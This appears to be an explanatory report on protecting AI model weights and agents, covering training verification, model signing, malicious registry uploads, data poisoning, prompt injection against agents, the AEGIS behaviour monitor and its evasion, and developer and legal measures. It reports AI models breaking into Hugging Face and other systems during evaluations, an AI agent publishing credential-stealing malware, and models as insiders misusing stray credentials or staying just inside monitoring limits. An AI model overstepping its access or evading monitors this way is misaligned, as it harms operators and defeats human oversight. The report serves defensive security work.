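With p at 1%, the verifier has a 99.3% chance of catching a trainer who falsified 500 steps, a 63% chance for 100 steps and a 1% chance for a single step. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a trainer who falsifies many steps to save money, but it is likely to miss a saboteur who needs to alter only a few.

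In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a system that works without a TEE. It records a compact fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every step, and replays occasional steps. Verifiers can later check that a particular document was, or wasn't, in the training data. With the system, training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. But an obfuscated program on the trainer's own machine signs the record, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge what it does. This is a strong assumption, because the trainer controls the machine and has a reason to cheat.

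### From the registry to the server

Verification often lapses at the last step, when the model is delivered to the server that will run it. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, studied KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes. Kubernetes can check a container's signature before starting it, but KServe usually downloads the model after those checks, using a name that someone could later point at a different file. The server then loads the file without checking it.

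Kliukovkin proposed that KServe's download component check a pinned hash, an OMS signature or both. A pinned hash blocks any change to a known file, while a signature lets the operator accept a new version without knowing its hash in advance. Hashing the file as it downloads added less than 0.1% to delivery time, compared with up to 53% for a separate pass afterwards. The proposal was still under review in July 2026. Even with the check, another program in the same pod might alter the file afterwards.

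No one seems to have published a count of signed models. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue, but Kliukovkin notes that checking those signatures when serving a model is still manual. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes signing of complete releases as "rarely applied in open model hubs". Both sources suggest that only a small share of models are signed, and the share of users who verify signatures is probably smaller.

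People may run a modified copy of a signed model instead of the original. To fit a model on a laptop, someone other than the original developer often *quantizes* it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. This changes the file's hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies. The person who quantized the model can sign the new file, but their signature doesn't rule out a backdoor.

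A user could instead repeat the quantization and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at 198 of the most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantized files. None recorded enough information for an outsider to do this, although the original weights and calibration data were potentially available for 148 of them. The missing details included compiler settings, which can affect how some calculations are rounded and so change the stored weights. In a trial with four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied the missing compiler setting and the precision of each part of the model, and reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Publishers could therefore make many of these files reproducible by recording a few more settings.

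### Malicious models on public registries

Signing would have stopped few of the known incidents, because most of the attackers published the models themselves. Many of them used *pickle*, a Python file format that can run code when someone opens the file. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported malicious models on Hugging Face whose deliberately broken pickle files evaded the site's scanner. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites this case in its study of such evasion. Safer formats exist, but *DITTO* (2026) still found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 recent, popular repositories.

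Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three registries between March and May 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One gave the attacker remote control of the victim's machine and was downloaded 108 times before it was detected. Four existing scanners caught between 29% and 93% of the 41. Ali and Case did better by loading each model in a separate process and watching what it did, which took a median of 12.3 seconds per model. This method misses code that stays dormant during the test.

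Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In a campaign called Mir2k, attackers hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of two model files, beyond the part that software reads. On 26 November 2026, they changed the chat templates so that the models would ask users to run a command that unpacked the program. The attackers could have signed both versions. A user who had pinned the earlier hashes would have avoided the new template but still had the hidden program on disk.

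Signatures are more useful against impostors. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported on fake copies of Alibaba's Qwen2 model that mined cryptocurrency, including one that contained no neural network. If Alibaba signed its models and users checked for its signature, the fakes would fail the check. Signatures offer weaker protection for modified models, since anyone may publish one. In November 2026, an AI agent uploaded a supposedly tuned version of Meta's Llama that stole passwords and keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Users wouldn't necessarily have expected Meta's signature on it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories that day, and the investigators found no real victims.

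Signatures also protect users when the registry is compromised. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that two models it was evaluating had autonomously broken into Hugging Face (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). An intruder who can replace a registry's files may also be able to replace the hashes it displays, but can't produce the original developer's signature.

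### Poisoned data with a valid signature

Signatures and provenance records don't help if the data were already poisoned when their owner signed them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and mixed in documents that paired a trigger phrase with random text. A model that learned the pairing would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

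About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their total length as about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest training run, and notes that 100 documents were generally too few. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control a fixed share of the data, and could plausibly place 250 documents on websites that a developer will later scrape.

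The experiment doesn't establish that 250 documents could make one of today's leading models leak secrets or sabotage code, because gibberish is a simple behaviour to implant and the largest model tested was much smaller. But if they could, the data team would hash and sign the poisoned dataset, and attested training would accurately record legitimate code using it to produce a backdoored model.

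The SL5 Standard, which covers RAND's highest security level, requires developers to examine the content of all outside data, which must first go to a staging area physically separate from internal systems. Automated screening then looks for poisoning and other hostile content in every format, including code and images. Data that pass can move to internal systems, while the rest go into quarantine, where people review all of them or a sample.

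Reviewers mostly see what the automated screening flags, so a poisoned document that evades it may never reach a person. Random checks wouldn't help much. If the 260 billion tokens were split into 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, a random sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 1% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents would send reviewers about 260,000 of them. Thiergart and colleagues call the best available defences "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and require developers to fund research into better detection.

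## Does zero trust still work when the requester is an AI agent?

Zero trust still limits what an AI agent can reach, but it can't detect whether an agent with valid credentials is still doing the task its user set. A policy engine checks the requester's identity and machine, and an agent passes both checks even if a malicious web page has just diverted it from that task. Developers can respond by limiting each agent's permissions and monitoring its actions.

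### Prompt injection and the hijacked agent

A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions where the model will read them, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. The attacker can type the instructions directly or hide them in a document, a web page or the output of a tool. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to summarise a week of evaluation logs, and one log contains an instruction to send the credentials file to an outside address. The agent is allowed to read files and use the network, so it has the permissions it needs to comply.

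Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) call this the *hijacked authorised agent* in *Attestation is All You Need*. They study scientific supercomputers, which many research groups share. Authentication keeps an impostor out of such a cluster, but a hijacked agent has a legitimate user's credentials, often for every project that user works on. It can also steal data by including it in the text it constantly sends to the service that runs its language model, over an encrypted connection that the cluster permits.

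A trust algorithm would probably let the agent through. In the earlier scoring example, an agent on an approved server would get 0.8 points for identity, device state and context, so a behaviour score of 0.1 would put it over the threshold. A hardware root of trust wouldn't change this, because the server's report about itself would be accurate.

Developers can filter out suspicious text and train models to ignore it, but Li and colleagues assume that nobody can block every injection, because agents read too many kinds of material. This assumption applies zero trust's assume-breach rule to the agent itself.

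### Identity, delegation and approval

The simplest way to deploy an agent is to give it a person's password or key. The NIST post *Back to the Future* calls this common and warns that it destroys accountability, because the logs don't show whether the person or the agent acted. If each agent has its own identity, such as a SPIFFE workload identity, a developer can bar all agents from reading whole checkpoints, or cut off one agent without locking out its user.

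The agent's credentials should also be narrow and short-lived. Many agents carry *API keys*, fixed strings that give whoever holds them broad access to a service, and these often end up in configuration files and logs. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) defines a stricter goal, *zero standing privilege*, in which the system grants each access right when a task needs it and withdraws it when the task ends. A credential can also require its holder to prove possession of a private key, so a copy stolen from a log is useless without the key. These measures don't stop a hijacked agent from misusing its own credential during a task.

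Agents usually act for someone, so the system needs a record of the *delegation*. A signed token can name both the engineer and the agent, and a policy engine can then grant only the rights that satisfy three conditions at once:

effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's scope

The symbol ∩ means that only what appears in every set is kept. Suppose an engineer may read models A, B and C, an evaluation agent may read any model but change none, and the task is to test model B. The agent may then read B and do nothing else. If it passes part of the work to a second agent, that agent should receive no rights beyond these. The rule would also stop an internal coding assistant from showing an employee restricted code they have no right to see.

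However, the rule checks each request separately, and Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that individually authorised steps can add up to an outcome nobody approved. For example, an agent with permission to read the staff directory, the on-call rota and the access logs could compile a list of the engineers best placed to access the model weights.

The system can ask a person to approve the most sensitive actions. NIST warns that frequent requests produce *consent fatigue*, in which people click "allow" just to keep the work moving. Attackers already exploit a similar weakness by sending login prompts until the victim accepts one. One remedy is to have the person approve a plan in advance, so the agent asks again only when it departs from the plan. A developer could reserve individual approval for a few actions, such as exporting a checkpoint or changing an access rule. The enforcement point should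 show the reviewer the exact action, because a hijacked agent could describe it misleadingly.

Official guidance on this is at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which consists largely of questions. It asks how to apply zero trust to an agent's permissions, how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need, and how to limit the damage after an injection succeeds. The proposed project covers agents inside an organisation but not external agents from untrusted sources.

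The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session that November. The centre was then still planning a project to demonstrate working systems. The NCCoE page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis and now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".

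Companies that answered a separate NIST request largely agreed on the basics, which Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises as unique credentials for each agent, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. The telecoms company Ericsson described agents as "new insiders" under zero trust. That agreement leaves open the harder question of how to write a narrow policy for an open-ended task.

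### AEGIS and the monitoring of behaviour

Li and colleagues built AEGIS, a system that checks whether an agent's actions fit its task. Before the agent starts, AEGIS gives it a profile of what the task requires. The profile lists the files the agent may use, the network addresses it may contact, how much data it may send, which tools and machines it may use, and whether it may share data with other agents. A person can write the profile, pick a template, or have a language model infer the limits from a description of the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in the cluster's scheduler so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.

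On each server, a monitoring program attached to the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, connects to the network, sends data or starts another program. Once a second, it signs this record and sends it to a central verifier. The verifier compares the record with the profile and with the activity of other agents. For example, it raises an alert if one agent writes to a file and another reads it soon afterwards. Depending on the severity, AEGIS can slow the job, cut it off from shared storage, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

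The team tested four classes of attack on a real server, three times each. AEGIS detected every attack. Detection typically took half a second because the team launched each attack midway through a one-second interval.

| Attack class | How the attack works | Data sent before detection (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned shared file | The agent reads research data containing hidden instructions | 68 bytes |
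| Shared server | Another user's job leaves instructions in a common temporary folder | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool | A tool returns hidden instructions with its normal output | 519 bytes |
| Coordinated agents | One hijacked agent leaves data where another collects and sends it | 503 bytes |

In separate simulated tests of four attacks, AEGIS caught three with its constraints alone. It also caught the fourth, a compromised tool, once the team added a list of known injection patterns. Three simpler defences (confining the agent to a restricted environment, auditing files and inspecting outgoing data) each caught two attacks, and software that looked for unusual behaviour in one agent at a time caught none.

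Li and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the rules, so their results show only that the mechanism works on attacks its designers had in mind. When they switched off any one of four specialised checks, exactly one attack got through. A basic policy that only restricted file locations caught none of the attacks. An attacker who knew the profile could try to stay within it, perhaps by sending a little data each hour over the permitted connection to the language model. A fairer test would give outside experts the profile and reward them for getting data out unnoticed.

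Detection also comes after the harmful action. In the simulated tests, three of the four attacks sent as much data before detection as they stole in total, so those thefts were probably complete by the time AEGIS detected them. At 10 gigabits a second, an agent could send about 625 megabytes in half a second. That is under 0.1% of a one-terabyte model, so stopping the job then would save the weights, but it is far more than enough for a password or a training recipe. Li and colleagues suggest blocking forbidden actions outright for selected resources, and developers should do this for anything small and secret.

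AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the actions were independent and typical, the result would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%, or 70 false alarms a day for an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day. Computing overhead is less of a concern, since the verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. In worst-case tests that only opened or read files, monitoring slowed those operations by 24 to 28%.

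The design assumes that the *control plane* (here, the scheduler, the verifier and the monitoring programs) and the kernel on every server are trustworthy. An agent that gained administrator rights could feed the verifier false records, just as the thief in the scoring example sent a false report of device state. Measured boot could show that the approved kernel and monitor started, but not that they stayed intact. It is safer to enforce the most important limits on a separate machine, such as a gateway that all the agent's traffic must pass through.

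### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's own AI tools helped them get in. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's report on the attack:

1. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were.
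2. In September, the attackers offered another engineer a job at a company that didn't exist, and sent him a coding test containing malware.
3. On 20 October, they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets. They took 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and others.

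The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied the accusation. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the AI tool was new. The familiar steps included reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission.

The zero trust control most likely to have mattered is a requirement that a second person approve any new script run against the signing service. With that rule in place, the stolen credentials alone wouldn't have been enough. The service could also have capped how much it would sign per minute. Both limits are enforced at the resource, so they work the same way whether the request comes from an engineer, malware or an AI agent. Faster revocation might also have saved some of the money, since the thieves were still taking funds nearly four hours after they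 began, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

Checks on the requesting device look less promising. The thieves worked through a Binance engineer's own computer, which may have passed any identity check, and a root of trust doesn't detect malware installed after start-up. Software that monitors the running machine might have done better, but the public record doesn't show what Binance was using.

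The AI tool is the least documented part of the theft. Press reports don't identify it or explain what rights it had. The attackers may have planted instructions for it to read, or used it through the engineer's login. If the tool had its own access to other developers' machines, limiting it to the engineer's rights could have blocked the third step. If it only had the engineer's rights, those rights were already too broad. The theft is weak evidence about prompt injection, but it is a good reason to review an internal AI tool's permissions as carefully as an administrator's.

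### The model as an insider

An agent can misuse its access without any attacker. Training may have given the model aims that its developer didn't intend, or the model may take a forbidden shortcut to finish a legitimate task. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit vulnerabilities or pick up forgotten credentials to gain more access. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face on their own during an evaluation.

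Even if a model rarely does this, an agent gets many opportunities. Suppose a model misuses 3% of the stray credentials it comes across, a figure invented for illustration, and each case is independent. The chance of at least one misuse in 100 cases is then:

1 − (1 − 0.03)^100 ≈ 95%

Least privilege gives an agent fewer opportunities to misuse credentials, because it can't use the ones it can't access. Developers should search an agent's environment for leftover keys before running the agent.

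Some defences against hijacking lose their value when the model is the insider. Checking for known injection patterns finds nothing, because nobody has injected any text. AEGIS's constraints still apply, because they limit what the agent does, whatever its reasons. A second agent that reviews the first one's requests adds less protection if both run the same model, because they may share the same flaw. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit its own profile, the policy engine's rules or the monitoring software. Companies impose the same separation of duties on human administrators.

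A capable model might still work out where the limits are and stay just inside them. If it writes software for the cluster, it could insert code that later runs with someone else's permissions, so its code needs independent review before deployment. Defences against an AI insider are less developed than those against human attackers, and the SL5 Standard defers measures against misaligned AI.

### What hardware attestation adds for agents

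Booth and colleagues ask whether organisations should tie an agent's identity to particular hardware or software, and how to enforce this. One way to enforce it is remote attestation. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can measure the agent's program and configuration, including a hash of the model's weights, the standing instructions and the list of tools. A key broker then issues the agent's credential only if these match an approved version. This exposes a substituted model or an altered list of tools. If the private key never leaves the TEE, a thief who copies the credential can't use it on another machine.

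Like any start-up measurement, this one covers the agent before it starts work. Injected text arrives later, as data, so it doesn't change any of the measured hashes.

The same limit applies to an agent's memory. *MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the shared memory of several agents inside TEEs, with a performance loss of less than 20%. Attestation shows users that the expected code is handling their data, and the cloud provider can't read it. But if a hijacked agent saves malicious instructions to that memory, the system will protect them like any other entry and may supply them to the next agent. Developers can reduce this risk by recording which agent wrote each entry and what it had been reading, so investigators can find and delete everything a hijacked agent saved.

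Hardware attestation can establish that the running model is the one the developer tested, but not whether the model's aims are sound, because a hash identifies the weights without revealing how the model will behave. Evidence about its behavior has to come from the developer's tests and from monitoring the agent at work.

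## What have AI developers put in place, and what are they required to do?

Apple and Google have deployed hardware attestation to keep users' data private from the companies that run the servers. The leading AI developers publicly describe different measures for protecting weights, mostly access controls and limits on outgoing traffic. EU and Californian law require the largest developers to address the security of their weights, but let them choose most of the measures.

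Attestation can serve either purpose, but the parties change places.

| | Protecting a user's data | Protecting a developer's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Possible attacker | The server's operator and its staff | Outside intruders, the developer's staff, or a customer who hosts the model |
| Who relies on the evidence | The user's device | The developer's key broker |
| What a valid result releases | The user's request | The key to the weights |

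A company can keep its administrators from reading prompts and still fail to stop one of them from copying the model from the checkpoint store.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple set five requirements for the service. The servers must not keep a user's data after answering, and technical controls must enforce this so that users don't have to rely on a company policy. Apple's engineers must have no privileged access to the servers. An attacker must not be able to single out one user's requests, and outside researchers must be able to check all of this.

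The user's device is the relying party, and it decides which servers may read a request:

1. Apple publishes a measurement of each release of the server software in a public transparency log.
2. A server starts, and its security hardware signs a report of the software it has loaded, along with the server's public key.
3. The device compares the reported measurements with the log.
4. The device encrypts its request so that only servers with matching measurements can read it. Apple's 2024 text, which a reader reposted on ComputerBase, describes this as wrapping the request's key to those servers' public keys.

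To record prompts, an Apple engineer would have to install altered software on a server. A user's device would not send requests to that server unless Apple had also published the altered software, where researchers could find it. A third-party relay hides the user's IP address, which makes it harder to steer one person's requests to a compromised server.

The log helps only if people examine what is in it. Apple publishes the server software and a virtual research environment that lets researchers run it on a Mac. AppleInsider reported that Apple also released the source code of some key components under a limited licence, including CloudAttestation, which builds and validates the servers' attestations. Researchers have to study most of the remaining software in compiled form, which takes more work. Rewards for reporting flaws start at $50,000.

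Apple also tries to protect its own PCC servers from physical tampering. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch, and it issues the server a certificate only after further checks at the data centre. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) includes an examination of this provisioning system by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, covering the year to 30 April 2026. A SOC 3 report gives an auditor's opinion on whether a company's controls worked as management described. This one is useful evidence that Apple followed its procedures, but such audits don't include attempts to break in.

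Researchers have found at least one flaw relevant to attestation in Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC). According to *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, a bug in the first ordinary program that runs when a PCC server starts allowed files to be written with full administrator rights. Apple rated the bug, CVE-2026-20685, as medium severity and fixed it. SoftwareSeni argues that the bug exposed a gap in what the attestation measures. If so, a server could have reported approved software while an attacker's files changed how that software behaved.

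### Apple's move to Google's data centres

In 2026, Apple extended PCC to servers it doesn't own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version that runs in Google Cloud on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX, along with Google's Titan chip. Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices accept only releases that Apple has signed. Google controls the buildings and employs the technicians, which makes cheap attacks on the memory bus a concern.

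Apple says it uses other protections alongside confidential computing. It treats everything from the firmware to the application as part of the trusted computing base, including the host's operating system, which confidential computing normally leaves out. A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys and receives no outside input. Another process reads network data first, the step at which a malformed request is most likely to trigger a bug. The system also regularly restarts the shared inference software so that an intruder can't stay in it for long.

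Two of Apple's other measures are directly relevant to stolen attestation keys. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, to which it can add entries but not alter old ones, similar to the list of approved chips that the TEE.fail researchers recommended. For any component that could leak user data, Apple also bases attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. After TEE.fail, how much this helps depends on whether both roots attest to the same physical machine.

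The Google Cloud version of PCC did not have all of these protections at launch. Apple said it would move gradually towards the full set during a summer preview, and promised to open live servers to researchers through its bounty programme later in the year. Until outsiders have examined those servers, the strongest evidence about PCC concerns the version on Apple's own hardware.

### Google's Private AI Compute

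Google announced a similar service in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* lists the service's first uses as more timely suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries of recordings in more languages. A phone opens an encrypted session with a front-end server and checks that server's attestation before sending anything. The front end then passes the request over encrypted connections to servers with TPUs, Google's AI accelerators.

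According to The Hacker News (2025), Google's main controls include isolating user data in virtual machines, encrypting memory, and blocking all command-line access to the TPU machines. Google also uses third-party relays to hide where requests come from, and anonymous tokens to confirm that a user is entitled to the service without revealing the user's identity to the inference servers.

The user has to trust Google more than a PCC user has to trust Apple's administrators, because Google designed the TPUs and decides which internal measurements are acceptable. Outsiders can read the code of Oak, the open-source project Google uses for attested sessions, but Oak covers only part of a request's path.

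The best outside evidence comes from NCC Group, a security company that Google hired. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers the overall architecture and, in more detail, selected components, including Oak's session library and the relay. The reviewers found a timing side channel in the relay that could let someone who watched when messages entered and left "unmask" users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because many people's simultaneous traffic adds noise. That is reasonable for a busy service, but the protection weakens when few people are using it.

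InfoQ (2025) reported that NCC Group had validated the design of Google's Private AI Compute against privacy and security guidelines. NCC Group reviewed only selected parts of the system, so its review doesn't show that every server in production follows that design. The full report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), concluded that Google had limited the exposure of user data unless Google as an organisation decided otherwise. The design therefore protects users well against a rogue employee, but less well against a decision by Google or a government order to the company.

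### How developers protect weights

Anthropic has published the most detail about its defences against weight theft. In May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says these include more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Its policy at the time excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers ASL-3 had to protect against.

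One control is *two-party authorisation*, which requires a second person to approve access to the weights. If one employee in 100 were willing to steal them, and the system paired people at random, both would be willing in only one pair in 10,000. The real benefit is smaller, because a thief can recruit an accomplice, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. Another control is *binary allowlisting*, which lets staff computers run only approved programs. Malware in an email attachment then doesn't run, though an attacker may still be able to misuse an approved program.

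Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger programme that began in April 2026, when the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Several of the changes apply zero trust directly:

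- fewer people and programs have standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data
- computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default
- internal services verify each other's identity before they communicate
- monitoring on each machine shows unexpected behaviour as it happens.

Anthropic published this account after several incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In the incidents it reported in July, a third-party testing company had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks testers to adopt two restrictions that would also hinder a thief: blocking every outside connection except the one to the model, and keeping the credentials for that connection outside the environment, where the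 model can't take them.

OpenAI said in June 2024 that access to storage holding sensitive weights in its research systems required approval from several people, and that its network allowed outgoing traffic only to listed destinations. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework commits the company to zero trust principles and to "hardware-backed security" for access to critical resources. Most such documents don't name the approach as explicitly. A hardware-backed credential is a private key that stays inside a physical security key or a chip in the laptop. An attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password still can't log in, although malware on the employee's laptop may be able to use the key while it is connected.

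Google had many of these controls before it had large language models to protect. Its staff use physical security keys, its servers boot from a hardware root of trust, the Titan chip, and Binary Authorization for Borg checks that reviewers have approved a program's source code before the program runs in production. Google cites Binary Authorization for Borg in its technical brief on Private AI Compute. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels to set goals for protecting model weights. It recommends about SL2 for models that could help with serious cyberattacks and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

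| Measure | Company | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by more than one person for access to weights | Anthropic, OpenAI | Deployed, by their own accounts |
| Outgoing traffic blocked unless approved | Anthropic, OpenAI | Deployed, by their own accounts |
| Approved-software list for staff computers | Anthropic | Deployed, by its own account |
| Code review enforced before software runs in production | Google | Deployed, by its own account |
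| Check that answers come from the approved weights | Anthropic | Prototype running on live traffic |
| Inference in isolated environments | Anthropic | Promised for the near future |
| Most of a list of security improvements | Anthropic | Promised by July 2027 |
| SL4 protection for models that automate AI research | Google DeepMind | Recommended in its framework |

None of the three companies appears to have published an outside test of whether a skilled thief could reach its weights. All hold general security certifications, but those mostly show that a company follows its own procedures. Publishing detailed descriptions of defences could help attackers, and Anthropic says it removed parts of its public Frontier Safety Roadmap for that reason. A developer could still let an independent team attack its systems and publish the result without the method.

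In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working on SL5, estimated that most leading developers were between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*). She said this was her own estimate and that companies don't publish the information. The estimate predates Anthropic's 2026 programme, so some developers may have advanced since.

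The companies have loosened their written commitments while reporting more measures. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new policy presents SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry and drops an earlier commitment to pause, but doesn't lower any existing protection. Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, relies instead on regular risk reports, some outside review, and the roadmap's nonbinding goals.

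### Limiting outgoing traffic

The most distinctive of these measures exploits the size of the weights. A password or a training recipe can leave a network in a fraction of a second, but a large model takes time to copy. The time is:

time = size of the weights / rate of outgoing traffic

A one-terabyte model file (8 trillion bits) can be copied out in 80 seconds over a fast data centre connection of 100 gigabits per second, probably before anyone has read the first alert. At one megabyte per second, copying it takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. A thief needs nearly all of the file, since a model with half its layers missing is of little use, so defenders who notice on the tenth day can still prevent most of the harm.

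Limits on outbound data work even when identity checks fail, because the gateway at the edge of the cluster counts bytes regardless of who sent them. A thief with an administrator's password, a forged attestation report or control of the server's kernel still has to send the data through that gateway. Anthropic expects its limits eventually to make undetected theft very difficult even for an attacker who has "otherwise significantly compromised" its systems. The gateway has to be a separate machine with its own administrators, or the same attacker could raise the limit. For this reason, RAND calls for hardware to enforce output limits at SL4.

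A thief can weaken the defence by compressing the weights. Ordinary compression software does little because the numbers look almost random, but quantizing them from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a terabyte to 250 gigabytes, and the stolen model often works nearly as well. A thief can also stay far below the limit, so that the theft looks like normal variation in traffic.

Suppose defenders have a 20% chance each day of noticing a theft that uses the full megabyte per second, and a 1% chance of noticing one that uses a tenth of it. These percentages are invented. If each day is independent, the chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − p)^d, where p is the daily chance of detection and d is the number of days the theft takes.

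| Theft | Time needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte at 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | Almost 100% |
| 1 terabyte at 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 8% |
| 250 gigabytes at 1 megabyte per second | 2.9 days | 52% |
| 1 terabyte at 0.1 megabytes per second | 116 days | 31% |
| 250 gigabytes at 0.1 megabytes per second | 29 days | 75% |

In this example, a thief who compresses the data and is willing to wait can undo most of the limit's benefit. The developer can lower the limit, but only if legitimate work doesn't need the bandwidth. It can also track total traffic over months, which may reveal a theft too slow to notice in a single day. The limit must cover the whole cluster, because if 20 gateways each allowed one megabyte per second, a thief using all of them could remove the full terabyte in about 14 hours.

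A developer that sends its model to a second data centre needs a fast connection for the weights, and that connection needs its own approvals and encryption. Answers to users are harder to restrict. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out four megabytes a second, which is above the limit in the example. An intruder who controlled the serving software could disguise pieces of the weights as answers to an accomplice's prompts.

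Anthropic's *inference verification* may help detect stolen weights disguised as model outputs. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. A disguised piece of the weights would fail the check because the model wouldn't have produced it. While building the prototype, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one harmless and extremely rare fault. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so how much data a careful thief could still hide depends on how exactly the check can predict an answer.

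Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in May 2025 and hasn't published the rate. As a side effect, engineers had to find out which data were leaving the network and why, which the company says improved its detection and response.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce it from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't specify what "adequate" means in practice. Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta declined.

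Signatories have to state which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. An appendix lists measures, including zero trust architecture as one way to prevent unauthorised network access. For unreleased weights, it calls for encryption with keys in a Trusted Platform Module and, "if feasible", confidential computing with attested hardware. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aims. The "if feasible" condition gives developers a lot of discretion, since they can cite the overhead of confidential mode in large training runs.

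California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies most heavily to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must also follow what they publish, and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law sets no minimum standard for the security itself, so a developer can comply with this part of the law by following a weak plan, and risks a penalty if it falls short of an ambitious one.

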